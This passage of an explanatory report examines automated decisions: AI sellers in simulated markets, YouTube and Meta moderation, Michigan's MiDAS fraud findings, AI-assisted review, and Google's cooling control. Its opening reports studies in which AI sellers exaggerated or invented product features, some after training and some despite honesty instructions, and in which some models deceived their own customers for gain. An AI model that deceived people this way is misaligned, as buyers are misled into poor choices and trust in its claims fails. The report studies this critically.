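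The damage to buyers depended on how much the sellers exaggerated. With the four milder models, buyers' success rate never fell by more than seven percentage points, and it rose in 11 of 16 simulated markets because the longer lists of features helped buyers identify good tools. With Gemini, sellers copied one another until their descriptions looked alike, and buyers then mostly chose the first tool listed. Their success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. The best Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%.

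An extra sentence telling sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration under Gemini mild. El and Zou's models had a similar instruction and still became more deceptive on average. A likely reason is that training changed the models themselves, while Tang's sellers only followed a prompt. But instructions can also fail without training. Tang and colleagues cite two experiments on this. In one, by Yang and colleagues, AI merchants that were told to beat a rival invented product features even when they were also told to be honest. In the other, by Liu and colleagues, some models deceived their own customers when they had an incentive to, while others almost never did. A company that lets an AI write its ads may therefore reduce false claims more by choosing a different model than by rewording the prompt.

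The collapse under Gemini probably overstates what would happen in a real marketplace. The buyers started fresh with each question, so they could not learn to avoid a tool that had failed them, and the researchers hid vendors' names and usage figures. Tang and colleagues recommend that marketplaces publish what each tool has returned in practice next to its description. Marketplaces can do this because they can monitor the tools as they run. Meta has data on clicks and many purchases, but to check an ad the same way, it would also need the shop's records of refunds and complaints.

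## YouTube's months with fewer human moderators in 2020

Advertisers have many complaints about Meta's automated ads, but no count of how often the ads go wrong. YouTube, by contrast, reports every quarter how many videos it removed for breaking its rules, how many removals creators appealed and how many videos it put back. In spring 2020, the pandemic sent many of its reviewers home and software took over part of their work, so the reports can be used to compare removals before and after the change. The comparison is imperfect because YouTube also decided to remove more of the videos it was unsure about.

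Normally, software scans uploads and flags those that seem to break the rules, and a human reviewer decides what to do with them. YouTube wrote in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* that reviewers find no violation in millions of flagged videos every quarter. If they cleared two million videos for every six million that YouTube removed, a quarter of the flags would be false alarms. The reviewers' decisions also train the software, so people supply the loop's measurements as well as its actions.

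In March 2020, YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos without human review, and warned that some of the removed videos might not break any rules. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Facebook and Twitter were also relying more on software and gave similar warnings. People still decided YouTube's appeals, but when software removed a video by itself, a person could now correct a mistake only after the removal, and only if the creator appealed.

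### Before and after

| | October–December 2019 | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube's post gives the success rates of appeals in 2020. The counts come from press reports on YouTube's quarterly data: WARC for removals in the first quarter, Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* for removals in the second, and Tubefilter (2020) for appeals and reinstatements. An earlier Tubefilter article (2020) covers late 2019. The last row is calculated by division, such as 161,000 ÷ 11.4 million.

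The first quarter of 2020 is an imperfect baseline because it includes the last two weeks of March, when the change had begun, and because YouTube removed about two million fewer videos than normal that quarter, according to WARC. Removals in the second quarter were 87% higher than in the first, but only 27% higher than the nine million removed a year earlier.

Software was the first to detect 95% of the videos removed in the second quarter, but a reviewer may have confirmed some of those removals. YouTube's published figures don't separate the removals that a person checked from those that nobody did, so the 1.4% covers both.

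### Why appeals do not give the error rate

The true share of wrongful removals in the second quarter was probably between 1.4% and 50%. The lower figure leaves out wrongly removed videos whose creators did not appeal, and creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. About three quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, according to MyJoyOnline, so many creators may not have bothered to appeal. The higher figure covers only appealed removals, and creators who have broken no rule have more reason to appeal than spammers do.

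The missing number is how many wrongful removals lead to a successful appeal:

wrongful share of removals = reinstated share of removals ÷ share of wrongful removals successfully appealed

YouTube's figures don't show what share of removals were wrong, because that depends on how many of the wrongful removals creators successfully appealed. If they successfully appealed half, 2.8% of all removals were wrong (1.4% ÷ 0.5). If they successfully appealed only a tenth, 14% were wrong.

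The change between the two quarters is more informative than the figure for either one. If creators were equally likely to appeal in both, the share of removals that were wrongful doubled and the number of wrongful removals roughly quadrupled. But creators may have appealed more because YouTube had told them to expect mistakes, or less because it attached no penalty to most unreviewed removals. Creators also have 30 days to appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, so some of the videos reinstated in one quarter had been removed in the previous quarter.

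The two ratios are extremely far apart for Google's shopping service. In the first half of 2025, users in the EU appealed against fewer than 0.07% of its automated moderation decisions but won 71% of the appeals that Google closed, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Anyone looking only at the appeals would think the software was usually wrong.

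Google Maps checks its software's decisions with a better method than appeals against removals. People judge a random sample of users' contributions, and Google compares their judgements with the software's decisions. The two agreed 88% of the time, with a plausible range of 81% to 92%. Unlike appeals, a random sample doesn't depend on who complains, and it can reveal violations that the software left up.

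### Missing reviewers and a wider net

With fewer reviewers, YouTube chose to let software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would not break its rules. It could instead have limited removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 videos. It gives 600 of them a high score, and 95% of these break the rules. It gives the other 400 a lower score, and only half of these do. Assume, generously, that human reviewers make no mistakes:

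| Policy | Videos removed | Wrongful removals | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check all 1,000 | 770 | 0 | 0 |
| People check 300 high-scoring videos and leave the rest up | 285 | 0 | 485 |
| Software removes only the high-scoring videos | 600 | 30 | 200 |
| Software removes everything it flags | 1,000 | 230 | 0 |

The second row resembles the option YouTube rejected, and the last row is an exaggerated version of the one it chose. Without reviewers, even the cautious software in the third row makes 30 wrongful removals. The last row has 200 more wrongful removals because the software also acts on doubtful flags, but this catches 200 more violations too.

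YouTube's figures can't be divided up this way, but the decision clearly mattered. The company accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, where removals more than tripled. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The rise in successful appeals therefore doesn't measure how much worse the software was than a reviewer applying the same standard.

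Whether to remove a video that might break the rules depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a video has a 10% chance of breaking the rules, removing it makes sense only if leaving up a real violation would do more than nine times as much harm as removing one that follows the rules. That could be true of a terrorist recruitment video, but hardly of a video with a misleading title.

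The benefit to YouTube of the extra removals is less clear. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, pointed out that more than half of the removed videos had no views. But 64.7% of the videos that software flagged and YouTube removed in late 2019 also had no views, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, so his figure is not evidence that removals had become faster.

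YouTube's best measure of missed violations is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break the rules. People estimate it by checking a random sample of viewed videos. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* warn that the data for late March and early April 2020 may not be representative, because the pandemic left too few people to check the samples. The shortage of reviewers therefore also made its effect on missed violations harder to measure.

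### Why YouTube withheld penalties

YouTube can restore a wrongly removed video, but an appeal can't always undo the harm from a penalty. Under its current rules, a channel gets a warning for its first violation and a "strike" for the next. One strike stops the channel from posting for a week, and YouTube closes a channel that gets three within 90 days. YouTube expected appeals to take longer in 2020, so a creator could have served the whole week before anyone reviewed the appeal.

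Because the software could make more mistakes without human review, YouTube issued no strikes for videos removed this way unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. Each mistake therefore did less harm. An agency that wrongly accuses a benefit claimant of fraud can do far more damage before anyone hears the appeal.

The number of channels YouTube closed stayed at about two million, even though video removals nearly doubled. One would expect this if withholding strikes worked, but it is weak evidence because more than 90% of the closures were for spam, scams or misleading content.

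### When the reviewers returned

In September 2020, YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing back human moderators, MyJoyOnline reported. Mohan said machines could not be as precise as people. In a passage quoted in Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice As Many Videos Between April and June*, he said human reviewers made more nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Software continued to find suspect videos, and people again made more of the final decisions.

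In a later quarter, probably in 2024, YouTube removed 9.1 million videos, received 369,000 appeals and reinstated 46,000 videos. Creators won 13% of their appeals, and reinstatements had fallen to 0.5% of removals. YouTube received more appeals than in spring 2020, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes a platform makes. The lower success rate can't be credited to the reviewers alone, because the software and the rules had also changed.

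### Who moderates now

YouTube still sends most of what its software flags to human reviewers. The software acts alone in high-confidence cases, mainly spam and copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected, and it can now issue some strikes. YouTube had the equivalent of over 8,600 full-time moderators in June 2025. In the second quarter of that year, 0.14% to 0.15% of views went to videos that broke the rules, up from 0.10% to 0.12% in the first. Google attributes a slight increase to stricter rules on online gambling, so the rate can rise even if moderation is no worse.

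TikTok relies much more on software. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that TikTok had fully automated 91% of the moderation decisions it recorded in an EU database in the second half of 2025. They also collected the platforms' own figures for how well their automated systems work:

| Platform | Precision: share of flagged items that broke the rules | Recall: share of violations caught |
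|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 86.4% | 0.15% |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the platforms, which may have calculated them differently. YouTube's recall, or detection rate, would mean that its software misses more than 99% of violations, although Google says the software is the first to detect the vast majority of what YouTube removes.

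Facebook and Instagram also reported an accuracy of 100%, but when few posts break the rules, software can come close to that figure and still miss many violations. Suppose 100 posts in a million break the rules. Software that catches 52 of them and wrongly removes two others makes 50 mistakes, so it is right about 99.995% of all posts while missing nearly half of the violations.

Even with high precision, a platform of TikTok's size can make many mistakes. TikTok recorded about 169 million decisions in the database in those six months, so roughly 154 million were fully automated. If 2.4% of those were wrong, that would be 3.7 million mistakes.

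By June 2026, large language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, and the company planned to cut human review of some kinds of content by more than 90% by the end of the year. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to the summary of a Financial Times report in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). People usually still handle appeals.

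### Newer models and human moderators

These models now do better than human moderators in Meta's tests, so the software of 2020 is a poor guide to them. On average they make 13% fewer mistakes and find 10% more violations, according to a Meta statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI found twice as much of it as human teams did, with over 60% fewer errors, according to daily.dev. If these results hold in daily use, a platform could reduce both kinds of error at once by replacing its reviewers, and YouTube's trade-off of 2020 no longer applies in the same form.

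Even so, the AI would make more mistakes in total than people did if it made over 15% more decisions (1 ÷ 0.87). Meta employees raised a similar concern with the Guardian in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). They also said the systems often remove posts that should stay up and struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English.

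An average can hide that kind of weakness. On Google Maps, automated decisions were right 93% of the time in English but 72% in Maltese. Meta's AI could therefore make fewer mistakes overall, as the company says, and still give some users worse decisions than they got before, as its employees say.

Layoffs have left "skeleton teams", and the employees also complain that it has become much harder to reach anyone who can fix a wrong decision. In 2020, by contrast, YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals because it expected more mistakes.

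Outsiders can correct only some of the mistakes. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute-settlement bodies in the EU overturned 52% of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the cases they closed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The bodies had reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, from people determined enough to pursue them, so the 52%, like YouTube's 50%, is not an error rate. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reported that one such body could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube did not share the content with it.

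Meta still needs people to write the rules and to train and evaluate the AI, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). A count of reviewed posts leaves out this work. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta trained its review model on human moderators' decisions, and Meta now has fewer moderators to make new decisions. A model can also learn the moderators' mistakes, and a check against their old decisions would count those mistakes as correct. To find these mistakes, Meta would need people to judge a random sample of new posts without seeing the AI's decisions.

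## Michigan's automated fraud findings, with and without human involvement

Michigan's unemployment agency let its software impose penalties, whereas YouTube withheld most penalties for videos its software removed without human review. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's system accused people of fraud, fined them up to four times the benefits in dispute and began collecting the money, often without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. The state later reversed most of these findings.

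The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) followed fixed rules, called logic trees, that the agency supplied. It did not learn from data. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* in December 2020.

### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the income that claimants reported. Employers often gave a total for the quarter, while claimants reported week by week. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* in 2018, MiDAS dealt with this by spreading the wages evenly:

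assumed weekly wage = wages for the quarter ÷ 13

Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. The formula assigns them $500 of income for each of the 13 weeks, so they appear to have hidden $500 a week while collecting benefits.

A mismatch could start a process that ran to the end without a person:

1. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
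2. If no reply arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.
3. If the claimant did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant said that the false information was unintentional.
4. MiDAS issued the finding, usually at night, and the claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

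Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to assess it. An earlier questionnaire had warned people that the agency would treat a failure to respond as fraud, but the new one did not include this warning.

The penalty was twice the overpayment for sums under $500 and four times for larger ones. One plaintiff received a notice that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, a pattern that suggests averaging. The agency demanded $362 for each week, or $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824. She later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case shows how the agency calculated the amounts but is not a proven false accusation.

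### How many findings were wrong

The state reviewed the findings in stages:

| How the agency reached the finding | Stage of review | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone | Final figures, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, with some staff involvement | Interim figures, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer, then an investigator | Final figures, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

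The well-known 93% reversal rate comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), which reports 20,965 reversals in a first batch of 22,427 findings. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, with roughly 44,000 findings reversed in all. If the 40,195 computer-only findings include the whole first batch, about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings were wrong.

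In most of the reversed fraud findings, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but should not have faced a penalty several times larger.

### What the investigators added

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone. The investigators may not have caused all of that difference, because the two sets of cases may have differed from the start. MiDAS opened the cases and referred some to an investigator, and the state did not explain in its announcement how MiDAS chose them. If the referred cases had better evidence, those findings would have been more accurate even if the investigators had approved everything.

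The figures could also understate how many false accusations investigators caught. The state reviewed only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it did not count anyone whom an investigator had cleared. Suppose the investigators started with 1,000 accusations, 850 of them false, as with the computer's, and never cleared anyone who was guilty. For 44% of the remaining findings to be false, they must have cleared about 732 innocent people and missed 118, which means they caught 86% of the false accusations. The 44% figure alone therefore cannot show whether investigators caught most of the errors or none.

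The more flattering estimate is open to some doubt. The district court found that staff made fraud decisions using the same logic trees as MiDAS, and those trees required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply. An investigator who follows that rule will repeat the computer's mistake. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages, so staff had let through the same kind of error that the software made.

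It was also hard to tell who had made a decision. In one plaintiff's case, an employee opened the file, but the changes that decided and closed it carried the computer's label, "batch". They took place within seconds, between 8 pm and 1 am. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decision.

CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that an examiner review each decision MiDAS proposed. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". So even if the agency had adopted this design, examiners would have had a good reason to agree with the software.

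### What the state stood to gain

Michigan commissioned MiDAS when the state was short of money. The unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. A 2011 law cut the maximum period of state benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and set aside money for fraud-detection software, Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports. The system cost about $47 million.

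Automation also reduced the need for staff. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, writes in the case study *Automated Stategraft* that the state laid off many employees in favour of computerised processes. MiDAS then decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had processed in either of the previous two decades.

Each finding of fraud could also bring in money. If the agency treated a $1,000 overpayment as an honest mistake, it could recover $1,000. If it called the same overpayment fraud, it could demand $5,000 plus interest. The penalties and interest went into a special fund, for which the published figures differ:

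- The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) reports growth from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016.
- The plaintiffs' complaint gives an increase of about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016.
- Kohl gives a rise from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started.

These figures are compatible. The $152 million is the fund's increase, the $155 million is its balance, and the $69 million is an earlier balance, from when the fund was still growing. The figures have different starting dates but about the same starting amount.

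The fund also held penalties from findings that the state upheld, so its growth does not show how much money came from false accusations. The final review led to refunds of about $20.8 million, far less than the fund's growth. The incentive was still strong, and in December 2016 the legislature used $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. That does not prove that officials kept the system running for the money.

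### Why the errors did not correct the system

MiDAS could act without waiting for a person, but it had no built-in way to check whether its fraud findings were correct. If someone never replied to an accusation, their record looked the same whether they were guilty or innocent, and MiDAS moved on to collecting the debt.

Many people did not know they needed to reply. MiDAS reopened claims up to six years old, so it often sent notices to people who had moved or stopped checking their online accounts. One plaintiff first learned of the accusation when the tax authorities intercepted her refund. The complaint alleges that the agency left well over 90% of calls about appeals unanswered. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

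The state eventually counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which nobody had appealed, so only about 7% of the findings reached the people best placed to spot the errors. An agency that took the lack of appeals in the other 93% as confirmation would have been badly wrong. The state auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of appealed fraud findings, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

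Judges identified the problem early. In April 2014, one blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS for a fraud finding against a landscaping worker who had accurately reported that he quit his job. In July, another wrote that MiDAS could not read the information the agency had gathered. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, also describes a claimant whose faxed form went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read. Each ruling cancelled one finding but did not correct the rules and missing data behind it for other claimants.

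Warnings inside the agency did not change the rules either. Stephen Geskey, who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director testified that she eventually switched off automatic fraud decisions because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Both accounts appear in a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. According to Kohl, however, the company that built MiDAS said officials asked about turning it off only after newspapers had made it a big enough issue.

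### What changed after August 2015

MiDAS kept running after August 2015, but staff had to decide every fraud case. The agency told Michigan Public that staff would also contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information (*State review*). In September 2015, the US Department of Labor warned that an automated system may not decide that someone has committed fraud. A court settlement in 2017 made the new practice binding, and the legislature banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%, which reduced both the harm from a false finding and the state's financial incentive to make one.

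It is less clear how much better the staff's decisions were. A critic told Metro Times that the agency was applying many of the same abusive standards through individuals instead of a computer. The complaint similarly alleges that staff used no more discretion than MiDAS had. The state's review covered only cases up to August 2015, so it cannot settle this.

The agency later made the opposite mistake when it removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic to pay a surge in claims faster. Bridge Michigan reported in 2023 that auditors estimated the agency had paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible. The 2015 reform had put a person in charge of reviewing suspicious claims before the agency accused claimants of fraud, but it did not ensure that anyone would look for suspicious claims.

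Only some of the people accused received compensation. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes a state supreme court ruling that limited the class action to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. A court approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, who would receive an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

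In 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that two supervisors were immune from personal liability. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and the judges found no clearly established law against that procedure. In 2024, Kohl wrote that the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline.

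Michigan chose Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS under a $78 million contract, and the agency's director said the new system would be operating by 2025. It is unclear whether it has fully replaced MiDAS.

### Software that points to errors and leaves the decision to officials

In some newer designs, AI helps an official check a case but doesn't decide it. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026). From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate counts both underpayments and overpayments, so a state gains nothing by paying people too little. But it is based on a sample of households that receive benefits, so it misses families the state wrongly turned away.

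In the simulated process, a caseworker makes a preliminary decision and an AI model compares it with the documents in the file. The model flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match a pay slip, and an experienced reviewer checks them before the state pays. Chohlas-Wood compared this process with statistical risk scores, which predict which cases contain errors but not where the errors are.

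Using AI flags and risk scores together brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions below the 6% threshold, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where the combination and risk scores alone could both reach the threshold, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

Much of that advantage comes from the study's assumptions, because it did not test a real AI model. It assumed that 80% of flags are correct, that a reviewer fixes 80% of the real errors flagged, and that each flag takes five minutes. An hour of checking flags therefore fixes about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). An ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour of ordinary checks corrects at most three parts, even if every part contains an error. The AI also can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, so in Massachusetts, AI flags alone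 left the state above the threshold.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a working system with real people. In a default judgment, a court rules against someone who has not defended the case. This resembles a MiDAS finding, except that the court is supposed to check the creditor's evidence first. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. An audit of 188 granted judgments found that 4% had defects so serious that the court should have refused them.

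The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the passages in the file that support its answer. They randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant and gave each student 12 real cases. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate. Their accuracy was about 94%, compared with about 88% for the other students, a difference of 5.3 percentage points.

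The assistant alone scored about 93%, so the students seem to have improved on it slightly, unlike the human reviewers in many of the general experiments. They caught most of its mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. Highlighted evidence probably helped, because checking a quoted date is quicker than searching 55 pages for it.

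The evidence is weaker for the most serious errors. There were only 11 reviews of cases that the court should have refused outright, and the share that students rejected rose from 73% to 82%, a difference of one review. The students also had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Overworked court staff with four minutes might rely on the assistant more.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the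 decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

Having a person merely pass on the computer's answer may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a fraud flag that staff almost always accept.

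Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough.

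The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but Article 14 does not yet apply to benefits systems. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, the Act might not cover software like MiDAS, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only follow rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such systems, since it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

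### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice or override its good advice. Green argues that requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame from the agency that chose the system to the employee who approved its output.

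Michigan's investigated cases fit this objection fairly well, since 44% of the findings were wrong despite human involvement. A law that required only a person's approval would have allowed all of them. But Green's argument doesn't justify removing people, because the findings that the computer made alone were wrong more often.

He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they rely on people to supervise it. They would have to show evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review. This would take time, and a test with attentive volunteers might not predict how staff behave after months of routine approvals. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the Los Angeles court, which could show whether the assistant still helps once people are used to it.

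## Google's data-centre cooling: a loop closed within fixed limits

Cooling is much easier to automate than fraud findings because a sensor can measure a server room's temperature within seconds, whereas MiDAS had no way to measure whether a claimant meant to deceive anyone. In 2016, software from Google's AI lab DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators applied them. By 2018, the software was applying the settings itself. Google reported large energy savings at both stages.

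### From advice to direct control

Servers give off a lot of heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry outdoors. Ordinary automatic controllers already ran this equipment, much as a thermostat runs a boiler. DeepMind's software began choosing the controllers' targets, such as the temperature of the chilled water.

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the first version. They trained neural networks on a data centre's past sensor readings to predict its power usage effectiveness (PUE):

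PUE = energy used by the whole building ÷ energy used by the computers

A power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1 means that cooling, electrical losses and other overheads add 10% to the energy the computers use. Other neural networks predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that broke the operating limits.

The operators said the advice had taught them some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but that applying it took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, 2018). The later direct-control system runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who spent three minutes checking and applying each decision would need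 more than 14 hours a day. Google's head of data centres, Joe Kava, said the project could also save "millions of dollars" in energy (VentureBeat, *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems*, 2018).

### How the system chooses a setting

Each turn of the loop has five steps:

1. Thousands of sensors send their readings to the AI, which runs in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
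3. The AI discards combinations it has little confidence in and those that would break limits set by the operators.
4. It sends the combination with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks that combination against its own limits and applies it.

If the AI breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically returns to its conventional rules, with a smooth handover to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

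The second check protects against a fault in the cloud software or a garbled instruction. It may not help if both sets of limits contain the same mistake, or if both systems rely on the same faulty thermometer.

Gamble and Gao give no formulas, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar algorithm that DeepMind and Google later used in other buildings. It trains ten neural networks on the same data and treats disagreement between them (the standard deviation of their predictions) as a sign of uncertainty. For a maximum temperature, the rules are:

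reject a setting if predicted temperature + disagreement > limit

then choose the setting with the lowest predicted energy use + disagreement

Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7°C, and the system has three options:

| Setting | Predicted temperature | Predicted power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 ± 0.2°C | 500 ± 10 kW | Chosen, with a score of 510 |
| B | 6.8 ± 0.4°C | 450 ± 10 kW | Rejected, because the water might reach 7.2°C |
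| C | 6.5 ± 0.2°C | 480 ± 40 kW | Allowed, but its score is 520 |

The system usually avoids settings it has little data on, even if that means losing some likely savings. About 5% of the time, it tries a promising but uncertain setting, because otherwise it would never collect data on whether that setting works. It applies even these experimental settings only if they fall within the limits.

### What the operators could still do

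When Google closed the loop, its operators went from being part of it to supervising it. They still set the limits and could override any action or leave AI control at any time. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind take 2 AI to control Google's data center cooling* (2018) describes an engineer who managed the system and could step in if it tried something too risky.

When operators left AI control, the conventional rules took over, so they did not have to run the plant by hand. The loss of operators' manual skills is therefore less dangerous here than in a system where a person must suddenly take over a difficult task. But somebody has to keep the rules up to date, since rules written for old equipment may not suit its replacement.

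### What the savings figures show

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied the settings | Operators | The AI |
| Reported saving | 40% | 12% at launch, about 30% nine months later |
| What Google measured | Energy used for cooling | Energy used per ton of cooling, a unit of heat removed |
| Comparison | Recommendations switched on and off | Past performance "before AI control" |
| Published evidence | A graph of one "typical day" at one data centre | A graph from September 2017 to July 2018 |

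The two versions were measured differently and against different baselines, and Google kept the second within a narrower range of settings for safety. The 40% figure is therefore not evidence that the system worked better when people applied its advice.

The saving was also much smaller as a share of the building's total energy use. Evans and Gao equate the 40% cut in cooling energy with a 15% cut in overhead, the part of PUE above 1. In a building with a PUE of 1.12, that would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and total energy use by about 1.6%.

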